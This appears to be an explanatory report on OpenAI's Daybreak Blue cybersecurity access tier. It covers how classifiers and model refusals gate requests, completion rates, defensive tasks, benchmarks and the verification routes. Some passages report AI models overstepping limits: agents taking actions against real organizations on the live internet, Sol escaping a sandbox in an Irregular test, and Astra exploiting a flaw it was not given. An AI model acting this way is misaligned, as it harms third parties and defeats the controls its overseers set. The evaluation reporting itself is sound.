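In this example, Blue gets 19 more of every 100 ordinary requests answered, compared with one more in every 200 on the published test. Blue helps more with ordinary requests even though the system checks stop a smaller share of them than of the test requests that Sol would accept. This is because the model answers nearly every ordinary request that gets past the checks. On the published test, the model itself refuses almost everything, so letting more requests past those checks makes little difference. GPT-5.6-Cyber scores much higher because OpenAI trained it to refuse less.

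The result for ordinary requests depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the system checks already let through 99% of these requests, Blue would raise the share answered only from about 94% to 95%, and few teams would notice. Blue would double the share answered if the checks let through half.

The assumption that Blue removes the first gate entirely is also doubtful, since some system-level blocks seem to remain. If half of the test requests that Sol would accept still fail the system checks under Blue, then Sol must accept 4% of the test requests, not 2%, and the standard checks must let through 37.5% of the requests Sol would accept. The published scores fit this version just as well. We can use them to compare the system checks under the two access levels, but not to tell how strict either is.

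Long tasks may widen the gap. OpenAI's defenses rely on serious help for an attacker taking dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, because having to defeat the safeguards afresh at each turn soon demands a great deal of effort. Repeated checks can also block an honest defender. If, again with invented numbers, an investigation takes 50 steps and each has a 98% chance of passing the system checks, the chance of getting through all 50 without a block is 0.98^50, or about 36%, assuming the steps are independent. The user can often retry after a block, but an agent working alone overnight may have nobody there to do so.

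These are guesses, because the August announcement, the GPT-5.6 system card and the Daybreak help pages give no completion rate for ordinary defensive requests, with or without Blue. The closest evidence is OpenAI's September report that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless requests and handled unsafe ones more safely, but that finding isn't specific to cybersecurity or Blue.

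The omission is awkward because Blue is meant for this ordinary work. OpenAI could run a few hundred everyday defensive requests through Sol with and without Blue, and record whether the system or the model caused each failure. Until it measures what Blue changes, the case for the tier's usefulness rests on defenders' complaints and OpenAI's own description.

### A request that can go either way

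The React request that OpenAI suggests new customers use to check their access is a harder case than either example in the table. OpenAI intends it as an authorized test on a local machine, but the React flaw lets an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

OpenAI also gives an example of a refusal. The model declines to build an exploit, but offers to write a tool that checks whether a system is vulnerable and to document the flaw's impact, how to detect attacks and how to fix the flaw.

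The refusal comes from the second gate. The request reached the model, which proposed something else. A user who rechecks the organization's Blue settings may find nothing wrong with them.

The suggested prompt may contribute to the uncertainty. It requests an exploit for a named flaw without mentioning that the test is local or authorized, so an attacker could have typed the same words. The model's alternative, a tool that finds unpatched servers, is useful but not a full substitute because it can't confirm that the patch stops the attack.

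The same request also casts some doubt on the two-gate model. In OpenAI's May comparison, one of the two outcomes under default access was a refusal by GPT-5.5 itself, but with trusted access it wrote the exploit. If approval affected only the classifiers, GPT-5.5 should have made the same decision in both cases.

Chance is one explanation, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Another is that OpenAI gives the model an instruction or signal that the user is approved, which makes it more willing to help. OpenAI hasn't said which is right. If Blue makes Sol more willing, part of the small gain on the published test could come from that willingness, and the system checks would account for even less of it.

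### Safety messages after approval

Blue users can expect to keep seeing some safety messages. These may appear because a request looks high-risk, seems too ambiguous to answer safely, or triggers a product control that still applies. OpenAI also lists using a standard model instead of a cyber-specialized one as a reason, and this always applies to Blue users because Blue includes no cyber-specialized models. OpenAI notes in its answers to common questions that Red doesn't end the messages either.

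Users can best judge what to do next from the form of the message. If the system temporarily limits access, sends the request to a fallback model or returns a `cyber_policy` error, the cause is outside the model. OpenAI tells approved users to check their model and settings first, and to contact support if a clearly defensive request still fails.

If the model has written a refusal, support is less likely to help, because the model's training can't be changed for one customer. The user can try a narrower request or accept the alternative offered. If the work requires exploit chains or tests on live systems, the organization will probably need Red.

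OpenAI recommends that people who encounter the additional checks on GPT-5.6 state a defensive goal and leave out exploit details the goal doesn't require, but says that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. The advice suits someone who wants to fix a flaw, but is less useful to an analyst whose job is to understand how a particular exploit works.

An approved user who contacts support should include the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task. OpenAI asks users not to send secrets, private keys or exploit targets unless it tells them to, so its staff may have to judge whether a block was a mistake without seeing details that would settle it.

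## The defensive work Blue is meant to enable

Daybreak Blue is for authorized defensive work. Under OpenAI's rules, the user must have permission to work on the system, and the purpose of the work must be to protect systems.

OpenAI requires users to own or operate the systems, accounts, networks or data they work on, or to have explicit authorization to test or analyze them. The word "defensive" and the Cyber Abuse Policy, which approved users must accept, both limit the purpose of that work. The policy forbids compromising an information system, as well as dual-use activities carried out "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization".

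Someone can pass one test and fail the other. An administrator who uses a legitimate login to read colleagues' mail has permission to be on the server but no defensive purpose. A student who probes a stranger's online shop, hoping to warn the owner about flaws, has a defensive purpose but no permission. The words "in excess" apply to a tester who is hired to check a company's website but follows a flaw into its payroll database.

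A model can't verify a user's permission or purpose from a prompt. Permission depends on an arrangement between the user and the system's owner, and purpose depends on what the user will do with the answer. A user can describe both or paste in a signed letter, but an intruder can forge a letter, and the model can't call the owner to check. A user's purpose can also change, and an exploit written to test a patch still works against a company that hasn't installed it.

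An agent can exceed its permission even if its user never meant it to. In one evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents working on a security challenge took 19 actions against real people and organizations on the live internet. AISI traced two of them to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running with its cyber classifiers off.

### The tasks

OpenAI's lists of uses for Blue differ slightly. Its August announcement named vulnerability discovery, secure code review, malware analysis, incident response and patch validation. The help page adds detection engineering and lists vulnerability triage instead of vulnerability discovery. It also assigns "controlled vulnerability research" to Daybreak Red, the higher tier, so it is unclear how long or ambitious a search for unknown flaws can be before it requires that tier.

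Vulnerability discovery starts with code that may have no flaws. A researcher studying a program that opens uploaded photos might ask what happens when a file's stated size is smaller than its actual size. The model can trace the false size through thousands of lines of code and then build a malformed photo that crashes the program. An attacker would take the same steps. Defensive research looks even more like an attack when agents search for flaws in bulk, which the conversation monitor restricts for users outside the trusted access program.

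A crash may be harmless, or it may let an attacker take over the machine. Triage means working out which, and deciding what to fix first. The model can trace how much of the program's memory an attacker could control, but the most convincing evidence is a working exploit, which an attacker could also use.

Sol seems better at finding possible flaws than at judging which ones matter. In an OpenAI test described in the GPT-5.6 system card, it investigated widely used, hardened software over several days and found credible memory flaws. In one case it gained some control through a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only turn into a crash. It never produced a complete exploit chain, which OpenAI attributed mainly to weak judgment about which leads to pursue and which crashes to ignore. A security team would still want a person to make those decisions.

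Secure code review is the defensive task that looks least like an attack. When a reviewer reads a change before release, the model might find that a new search box passes whatever the visitor types straight to the database. It can then rewrite the query safely. Standard access already covers this. The reviewer is more likely to have trouble when a colleague doubts that the flaw is real and the reviewer asks the model for an input that would make the database return its customer records.

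A malware analyst examines a suspicious program, perhaps from an employee's laptop, to learn what it does and how to remove it. The source code is rarely available, so the analyst works backward from the compiled program, which is called reverse engineering. The model can turn machine instructions into readable code, undo the scrambling that hides the program's text, and list the files and internet addresses to look for on other machines. A classifier may mistake this work for malware development because the prompt contains malicious code and the analyst asks how it hides or steals.

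Test results give good evidence that Blue's models can do this kind of work. GPT-5.5 solved one AISI reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, and Digital Today reported that a human expert might need about 12 hours for it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of the problems in SRE-Bench with four attempts at each. The benchmark has 262 compiled programs, some related to malware, and the model must meet six objectives to get credit for a program.

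Detection engineers write rules that search a company's logs for signs of an attack. For example, a word processor that opens a command window may be running a malicious document, so the engineer wants an alert when this happens, but not when the accounts department runs its monthly macro. The model can draft the rule and predict which innocent programs would trigger it. To test the rule, the engineer has to produce the suspicious behavior on a test machine. The engineer will also want to know how an intruder could get around the rule, but asking the model this is a request for help with avoiding detection, which OpenAI said in May its safeguards would still block for approved defenders.

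Incident response begins when an alert turns out to be real. The responder has to find out how the intruder got in, which machines they reached and whether they are still there. The model can combine logs from many machines into one timeline, decode the intruder's commands and suggest which accounts to lock. But the responder pastes in real attack commands and asks what each one does. They may also ask what else the intruder could reach with a stolen password, which an intruder would ask too. A blocked answer does more harm here than in code review because the intruder may still be active.

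Patch validation checks that a fix stops the attack without breaking anything else. As in the React example, the model writes a test that should succeed on the old version and fail on the patched one. Running it on the old version confirms that the test works, since a broken test would also fail on the patched version. The test is often an exploit, so standard safeguards may stop the request.

Attackers can learn from patches as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the security lab asked Sol to escape from a sandbox. The sandbox's developers had added a bug fix to their public code 55 minutes before the test began. Sol found the fix, determined that the installed version still had the flaw, and escaped five hours after the fix appeared. Ordinary users got the fix in a release four days later. An attacker with a similar model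 would have had most of those four days to use the flaw.

### Completion rates with and without Blue

A before-and-after comparison for Blue does exist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out on September 3, gives the share of security tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra completed at each access level:

| Type of task | Sol, standard access | Sol with Blue | Astra, standard access | Astra with Blue |
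|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue, both models also completed 100% of the tasks in vulnerability discovery, analysis and patching.

Blue had a much larger effect in these results than on the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, where it barely changed Sol's score. The results also provide a measurement of defensive work, which was missing in August, when the case for Blue's usefulness rested only on defenders' complaints and OpenAI's description of the tier. For a team that needs to show that a flaw is real, Blue can turn a model that nearly always fails to help into one that nearly always helps.

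The figures also suggest that the ordinary system-level checks stop roughly nine in ten of the tasks that Sol itself would accept. This assumes, as in the two-gate model, that Blue removes those checks and leaves the model's own decisions unchanged. Sol then accepts 90% of the proof-of-concept tasks and 66% of the red-teaming tasks. With standard access, the rates are 5% and 8%, so the checks let through about 6% (0.05 ÷ 0.90) of the proof-of-concept tasks that Sol would accept and about 12% (0.08 ÷ 0.66) of the red-teaming tasks.

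In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra's system safeguards blocked 92% of exploit-development and red-teaming activity in a set of tests for defensive use, which fits this estimate. Approval might also make the model more willing to help, as the React example hinted, so the safeguards may not account for the whole gain.

OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and the discussion in the card doesn't describe the individual tasks, give their number, or specify whether a "completed" exploit had to work. The results for Astra with Blue are also of little use to most Blue customers, because their access doesn't reduce that model's refusals. Still, a rise from 5% to 90% is too large to be due to chance unless the test had very few tasks.

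The red-teaming result is surprising because OpenAI assigns red teaming to Daybreak Red. Yet OpenAI describes the increase as support for "broader authorized adversarial testing", which sounds like an intended use of Blue. Sol will help with a lot of work that the help page reserves for Red, so a Blue user can't tell from the model's answer whether the work belongs in the tier.

### Cases near the boundary

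**Reproducing a known flaw to confirm a patch** fits Blue if the user does it on a system they control. OpenAI names patch validation as a use of the tier, and the 90% completion rate suggests that Sol will usually write the exploit. However, the help page lists "proof-of-concept exploit development" under Red. OpenAI may mean that a short test for a known flaw belongs in Blue and that turning a new flaw into a reliable exploit belongs in Red. That distinction would be sensible, but OpenAI doesn't state it, so a team that writes exploits every week would be wise to ask OpenAI before relying on Blue.

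Blue is also suited to analyzing live malware, meaning samples that still work. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet. This matters most when the malware attempts to spread.

The permission test is less obvious for malware, which the analyst didn't write and doesn't own in any ordinary sense. The analyst does control the copy and the machine it runs on, which should be enough. But the server the malware reports to belongs to someone else, possibly another victim, so probing it without authorization would break the rules.

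Purpose also limits what users can request. An analyst can ask how the sample encrypts files, but asking for a version that antivirus software will miss is malware development. A researcher who wants to rebuild one harmless part of the sample to test a detection rule falls between these cases. OpenAI gives no rule for this, and its help page makes the boundary less clear by listing malware analysis under both "defensive operations" and "authorized offensive testing".

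Both tiers prohibit scanning a supplier's system without permission, even if the supplier holds the company's customer data and the company has good reason to worry. The Red tier changes what the models will do, but it gives the user no rights over anyone else's systems.

OpenAI asks for explicit authorization but doesn't specify that it must be in writing. A clear yes over the phone might satisfy the rule, though a company could have trouble proving it later. It's less clear whether a contract that lets the company audit its supplier is enough, because a right to inspect records may not include a right to scan the network. The company can still look for the supplier's vulnerable products on its own machines without asking anyone.

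The model may not detect that a scan is unauthorized, because the request contains the same internet address and the same instruction to check for known flaws whether or not the supplier has agreed. Users therefore can't treat the model's compliance as a sign that they have permission.

**Penetration testing a production system**, one that real customers depend on, requires Red. The owner's permission is necessary but isn't enough to allow the work under Blue. OpenAI uses this as its example of a request that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses even without the system-level guardrails.

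It is less clear whether milder versions belong to Blue or Red. The August announcement lists "security assessments" among the tasks Blue helps with, and a penetration test is one kind of security assessment. Sol's 66% on red-teaming tasks shows that it often complies, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of those tasks, if any, involved live systems. Sol may well be more likely to comply when the target is a copy of the production system filled with invented customer records, but the help page assigns penetration testing to Red with no exception for test copies.

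### How skilled Blue's models are

A model that doesn't refuse a task may still do it badly. ExploitBench tests how well a model can turn known flaws into exploits, using 41 flaws in V8. The model gets the vulnerable code, the patch and a short description, but no proof of concept. The grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A model that shows eight of them across its five attempts scores 50% for that flaw. Under a change OpenAI made in September, full code execution in any attempt scores 100%.

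The limit on turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result) may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.6-Cyber, because the lead narrowed when OpenAI raised the limit from 300 to 600. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length and use more tokens, so a tight limit may hurt it more. The result is useful to Blue users because it shows that the general-purpose model can compete with the specialized one while typically reasoning less and using fewer tokens.

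ExploitBench scores probably overstate what all the models can do. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it used another V8 flaw it had learned in training. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on the original benchmark, but on OpenAI's newer set of recently disclosed flaws its best success rate was 5.5%, compared with 31.5% for Astra. The original benchmark awards points for partial progress, so its scores aren't directly comparable with these success rates, but 5.5% is a more realistic guide to what GPT-6 Sol can do with a new V8 flaw.

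OpenAI's test of vulnerability discovery and report writing is closer to a defender's job. An agent receives a codebase with a known vulnerability and only a general instruction to look for flaws. It earns points for finding severe flaws that someone can act on, writing a working proof of concept and submitting a good report. Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber both beat GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol, which OpenAI blamed on its short reports. Short reports matter because a maintainer who can't follow a report may not fix the flaw.

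The September system card also compares general-purpose models that Blue covers. These are the highest scores it gives for each:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines and demonstrate them | 79.1% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 30.3% | 22.1% | 11.6% |
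| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws in software similar to OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

OpenAI found no clear improvement in cyber capabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol to the newer GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its higher scores by using more tokens. When both models used about the same number, GPT-6 Sol did better on ExploitGym and about as well on SEC-Bench Pro. A team investigating one difficult flaw may therefore prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6 Sol looks better for checking a large amount of code cheaply. Astra scored 85.4% on SEC-Bench Pro and succeeded on 10 of the 22 Sandbox Bench targets, which gives some idea of the capability unavailable to Blue users.

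The best-known outside result comes from AISI. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, the model has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol finished in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. This suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol is better at the task, but there were too few attempts to be conclusive. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if the models were equally good. AISI recorded 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in another round of testing, which would make the gap even less convincing.

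Results on AISI's shorter tasks were similar. On expert-level challenges, Sol scored 95.0% (with a margin of error of about 10 points) and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% (about 12 points). GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4% on expert tasks in an earlier evaluation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so comparing scores from different rounds is risky.

The simulated network was also an easy target. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out that it had no active defenses, and the model began with access to it. In a second simulation, Doing Life, every machine had antivirus software. Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts but never finished. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if someone had already given it access and told it to attack.

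The Last Ones is an odd way to show a model's value for defensive work, because it tests a 32-step intrusion, which is the kind of work Red is for. The result does show that Sol can keep track of a long sequence of events, which should help a responder reconstruct an intrusion. But neither the simulation nor the exploit benchmarks require a model to read logs, remove an intruder or write a detection rule. The evidence for Blue's models is therefore strongest for finding and reproducing flaws and weakest for detection and incident response.

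Irregular tested Sol on real products, with no planted flaws and no hints about where to look. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%, and none of the nine in the hardest group. In one challenge, it found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database that let a user with read-only access run commands on the server. Irregular estimated that an experienced person would need several days to find and exploit it. Irregular tested Sol without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in deployment, so a Blue user might get less help.

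Sol later solved 34 of 226 challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, while Astra solved 86. The set of challenges had changed by then, so Sol's increase from 10% to 15% doesn't show that the model improved. Neither model succeeded against the hardest targets. A Blue user can reasonably hope that Sol will find an important flaw in ordinary software, but if it finds none, that is poor evidence that the software is safe.

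### Patch the Planet

OpenAI's largest public set of results from defensive work comes from Patch the Planet, a project to find and fix flaws in open-source software. OpenAI runs it with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers check the models' findings and help write the fixes. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the first week covered 19 software projects, including the file-transfer tool cURL and the programming languages Python and Go.

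The totals have grown quickly. The August and November 1 figures below come from two versions of OpenAI's *Daybreak* page, and the November 5 figures come from Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*.

| Date | Projects under review | Issues found | Patches written | Patches accepted | Patches as a share of issues | Share of patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 41 | 858 | 263 | 143 | 31% | 54% |
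| November 1 | 65 | 1,885 | 661 | 458 | 35% | 69% |
| November 5 | 72 | 2,055 | 679 | 472 | 33% | 70% |

On November 1, about a third of the issues had a patch, and each project's maintainers had accepted fixes for 24% of them overall. Since the August totals on OpenAI's *Daybreak* page, the number of issues had grown by 1,027 but the number of patches by only 398.

The share of patches accepted doesn't measure their quality, because the count includes no rejected patches. Of the 679 patches, Trail of Bits counted 472 as accepted and the other 207 as open on November 5. Either maintainers had rejected none or the count leaves rejected patches out. The rise from 54% to 70% shows that maintainers were working through the queue, but it doesn't show that the patches got better.

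Patch the Planet's results don't show how many of the issues a team with only Blue would have found. The project began in June, before the tier existed, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the research as using its "most cyber-capable models". In the first week, the engineers used Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. GPT-5.5-Cyber is now a Red model. OpenAI doesn't break the later totals down by model or access tier.

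Such a team would also lack the Trail of Bits engineer who spends a full week on each selected project. Maintainers' comments suggest that the engineer matters a great deal. One maintainer wrote that AI-generated reports are usually right that a bug exists but almost always wrong about the project's security model (what the software is supposed to protect and from whom). The same maintainer found the Patch the Planet reports correct and realistic about the danger, and the patches needed only minor changes. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they are probably more favorable than average.

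The September completion rates show that Blue gets more tasks done in OpenAI's own tests, but not how much sooner a real security team fixes a flaw. OpenAI has published no trial that isolates Blue's effect. To do so, it would need to give similar teams the same projects and model, turn Blue on for only some teams, and compare how many flaws they fixed and how long it took.

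## Who is approved: individuals, organizations and partners

Before approving an applicant for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI considers who they are, how far it can trust them and how they plan to use the models. OpenAI says on its help page that a contract or purchase does not guarantee approval.

Besides identity, trust, risk and intended use, OpenAI considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Assessing that ability requires a subjective judgment, although OpenAI argued in April for "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, so that it would not decide arbitrarily who gets access. A famous security company would presumably score better on this factor than a hospital with a two-person security team, which may need the help more. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight the factor carries.

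There are separate routes for individuals, organizations and partners:

| Route | Who it is for | Main checks | Tier | Whose systems it helps protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Adults in supported regions with an eligible paid plan | Account security, a physical security key, identity | Blue | Any the person owns, operates or has permission to test |
| Organization | Companies, public bodies and other institutions | Business verification, OpenAI's own review | Blue, or Red with separate approval | Mainly the organization's own |
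| Partner | Security companies, service providers and consultancies | Whether the planned product or service suits the program | Blue or Red | Customers' |

### The individual route

Individuals can apply only for Blue, although in August OpenAI described both tiers as available to "approved individuals" as well as organizations.

Applicants must be at least 18 and live where OpenAI offers Daybreak. OpenAI says on its troubleshooting page that some regions are excluded, but doesn't list them. In July, IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI was also taking steps to restrict access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions.

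The application then goes as follows:

1. The applicant signs in to the account they want to use and opens the Daybreak checklist, which shows whether their paid plan qualifies.
2. They turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that replaces passwords with stronger ways of signing in. They register at least two sign-in methods, including one that works across devices and one physical security key. A single key can meet both conditions.
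3. They save a set of recovery keys and sign in again, since enrolling signs them out of every device.
4. They verify their identity. The firm Persona processes the check, which in April used a photo of a government-issued ID, according to the blogger Simon Willison.
5. They choose which physical key or keys will count for Daybreak.
6. They return to the checklist for the result. Finishing every step doesn't guarantee approval.

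None of these steps requires applicants to describe their work, although OpenAI says it may ask about it during the review. In August, the company also listed "legal attestations" among its access controls. For individuals, OpenAI may therefore be relying on little more than the applicant's promise about how they will use their access.

### What the physical key does

A FIDO2 security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. FIDO2 is a standard for signing in without a password. When someone registers the key with a website, the key generates a pair of linked codes. It gives the website the public code and stores the private one, which never leaves the device. At each sign-in, the website sends a random challenge, the key signs it with the private code, and the website checks the signature against the public code. A thief can't reuse an old signature because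 each challenge is different.

The key also checks which website is requesting the login. An employee fooled by a copy of OpenAI's login page might type a password into it, but the key won't produce a signature that works on the real site. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, explains in *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* that this defeats both ordinary phishing and attacks in which a fake page relays messages between the user and the real service.

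The passkeys many people already have on a phone or in a password manager don't meet the Daybreak requirement, because software can often copy them between devices. OpenAI requires a physical security key with current FIDO2 certification and a private cryptographic key that nobody can export. When the user registers the device, it must also send signed information about its model, a step called attestation, so that OpenAI can tell a suitable physical key from other authenticators.

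Some genuine keys fail these tests. OpenAI names two, the TrustKey T110 and T120, as currently ineligible. OpenAI says Advanced Account Security itself works with any FIDO-compatible key, so someone could buy a key that protects their account but doesn't qualify them for Daybreak.

The requirement makes sense because the easiest way around an identity check is to take over the account of someone who has passed it. Yubico (2026), which sells the keys and so has an interest in promoting them, argues that they disrupt a criminal trade in verified accounts. The reasoning is sound for accounts that thieves steal remotely, but weaker for accounts that their owners sell, since the seller can mail the key to the buyer.

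### Deadlines and objections

In May, OpenAI told individuals who used its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security by June 1. In its August announcement, it required hardware keys for all individual accounts from September 1, and its troubleshooting page still gave that date on August 20. The help page later listed October 1 as the deadline for existing users. New applicants probably needed a key from the start of September, although OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly.

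The requirement covers only individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, although Yubico wrote on September 1 that it covered every member. Organizations have their own onboarding process, and in May they could instead attest that their employees signed in through a phishing-resistant company system.

The research firm Forrester raised several objections to the requirement in *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. Someone has to buy the keys, ship them and replace lost ones. People with limited dexterity or vision may find them hard to use. The keys may also be difficult to get in some countries, which would shut out defenders there however qualified they are. Yubico has extended its discounted two-key bundle to ten more countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico, and OpenAI accepts keys from other makers, but neither helps someone who can't get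 a qualifying key delivered.

Forrester also saw a dilemma for software that sends requests through the API. Requiring a tap on a physical key for each request would prevent automation, but without that requirement, a thief who stole a signed-in session could use the models without the key. OpenAI appears to have accepted the risk of theft. Its setup instructions say that software in an approved project authenticates with an API key, which is a string of text, and they mention no tap. This allows automation, but the physical key doesn't protect an API key that a developer accidentally publishes.

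Individuals, such as freelance malware analysts, can apply only for Blue, the lower tier, and need a hardware key for it. OpenAI's onboarding guide for organizations doesn't mention a hardware key for their employees, even those using Red. Forrester's headline is misleading about the hardware key requirement.

### Work accounts on the individual route

Suppose a malware analyst at a hospital wants Blue but the hospital hasn't applied. When she tries to enroll with her work account, she can't find Advanced Account Security in the settings, because it isn't available for accounts that an enterprise manages or for addresses on a domain that an organization has verified and claimed. She can ask the hospital to apply as an organization, or apply herself with a personal account, though that might break the hospital's rules on handling its files.

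This has caused trouble for at least one existing user. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user with access since mid-April wrote that their work address was ineligible for Advanced Account Security. OpenAI's support staff suggested using a personal address. The user created a new account and completed Persona's identity check, but then saw a message saying that OpenAI couldn't verify their identity or that the account was ineligible.

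People approved for Blue as individuals must still meet the individual requirements if they join a ChatGPT Business workspace. They are exempt only if the organization itself is approved.

An approved user can also lose Blue by turning off Advanced Account Security, removing their only qualifying key or switching to a plan that doesn't qualify. Fixing the problem doesn't restore access automatically. Someone who lost access over account security has to verify their identity again, and OpenAI may reject the new application.

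A user who loses their physical key can regain the account with a recovery key after a 48-hour wait. If they have no recovery key and no other way to sign in, they may lose the account permanently, because support staff can't reset the password or switch off the protection. A second physical key is optional, but anyone who depends on Blue for a living would be wise to buy one.

### The verification fault of August 2026

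On August 19, nine days after OpenAI opened the tier, approved individuals began reporting that they had lost access to Blue. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that they had passed verification on August 11 and had been using Blue since then. Another user had held trusted access for more than a month. The Daybreak page now showed them a prompt to start verification, as if they had never applied.

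OpenAI posted a notice in the thread blaming a technical issue that affected "a limited set of users", without saying how many. It emailed those users asking them to verify again. On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI wrote that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from affected individual Blue accounts. It called this its own error and apologized.

It is unclear from the two statements what the fault was. It may have wiped out valid approvals, going by the forum notice. The troubleshooting page suggests that OpenAI removed the access deliberately after fixing the process, perhaps because the fault had let through people who hadn't properly qualified. OpenAI also said it would judge new applications under its current requirements and might reject them, which makes more sense if some of the original approvals were mistakes.

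Several users then wrote that they had followed the emailed instructions and failed. One said that OpenAI's page marked the attempt as failed even though Persona had accepted the ID, and another couldn't start the process at all after three rejections. These people lost access they deserved if the fault had wiped out valid approvals, but if it had approved people wrongly, at least some of the rejections may have been correct. The thread doesn't show which happened. It also doesn't show how many others got their access back without difficulty, because it attracted people with problems.

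Support staff told one user who failed verification that they couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result. On August 20, the troubleshooting page said that Daybreak verification allowed no retries or appeals, but it also told the affected users to reapply. The current version allows another attempt if the verification page offers one, but support staff still can't overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it.

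In April, OpenAI wanted to rely on automated evidence of trust "rather than relying on manual decisions". Automation makes it harder for an employee to favor a friend or a famous company, but an applicant whom the system wrongly rejects has no person to persuade, as the August fault showed.

### The organization route

An organization first fills out an intake form. Persona then emails the contact named on the form and asks them to complete a Know Your Business check. Banks use such checks to confirm that a company legally exists and to find out who owns or controls it. OpenAI doesn't list the documents Persona requests.

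After that, OpenAI checks the organization's eligibility and suitability itself. Persona can help establish that a company is real, but a real company may still have no security team or want the models for something OpenAI doesn't allow. If OpenAI approves the application, it tells the organization which tiers it can use. The organization then confirms which people, accounts and models the approval covers.

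The last stage is provisioning, when OpenAI sets up access and sends the organization's administrator a welcome email. The administrator then has to turn on Daybreak for the right people. OpenAI gives no timetable. In August it said that verification might be quick, but that the start of access would depend on the wider review and provisioning.

A company that buys OpenAI's models through Amazon's Bedrock service still needs OpenAI's approval.

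OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces by September 3, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). They included cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement. In April the company had talked about expanding to hundreds of teams, so the program seems to have grown considerably, though a team and a workspace aren't quite the same unit. OpenAI didn't say how many applicants it had rejected, so outsiders can't tell how selective it is.

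OpenAI announced on September 10, in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), that it would approve every verified US federal, state, local and tribal government entity for Blue, at half the standard commercial price. The agreement behind the offer runs from October 1, 2026 to the end of 2028. This is the closest OpenAI has come to publishing an objective rule for Blue, since applicants only have to show that they are government entities. The rule is also rather blunt, because it covers a county office with no security staff but not the private company that runs the county's water system, which has to go through the ordinary review.

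### Extra requirements for Red

OpenAI's automatic approval of government bodies doesn't extend to Red. They have to request it separately and pay the full commercial price.

An organization with Red must pass the stronger verification and enforce single sign-on wherever it uses the tier. Single sign-on lets employees reach many services through one login that their employer controls. Enforcing it means blocking other ways to log in to Red, such as an old personal password. When a penetration tester leaves the company, the administrator can disable that one login to end the tester's access to Red and the other services.

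The choice between the tiers depends on the work, but OpenAI publishes no scoring rule. It doesn't say publicly how many penetration tests a year justify Red, what experience the team should have, or whether a strong record makes up for a small staff.

As a rough guide, OpenAI said in May that more specialized access becomes relevant only when the model still refuses authorized work. A team could start with Blue, keep a list of legitimate tasks that the model refused, and use it to support a Red application. This works less well for red teaming, because GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue often complies with those requests.

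### Partners and their customers

OpenAI forbids users approved through the organization route to enable Daybreak for customer-facing applications or to give outsiders access, a restriction that many security companies can't accept. OpenAI's onboarding guide defines internal use as work by the organization's own authorized team and explicitly excludes "externally offered security services".

A consultancy with ordinary approval may therefore use Blue to protect its own network. It apparently may not use Blue to review a client's code for a fee, even with the client's written consent, because that work is authorized but not internal.

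The Daybreak Cyber Partner Program is for companies that want to do such work. When OpenAI started it in June, participants could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in their security products and services, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. Partners can now have Blue or Red, depending on their needs and the work.

On August 10, OpenAI named 16 partners. Seven are technology companies: Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos, Akamai, Fortinet and Cloudflare. The other nine sell services, and include large consulting and accounting firms such as Accenture, KPMG and PwC, and two security specialists, NCC Group and SpecterOps. The group is more varied than the "16 major cybersecurity vendors" described in CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*.

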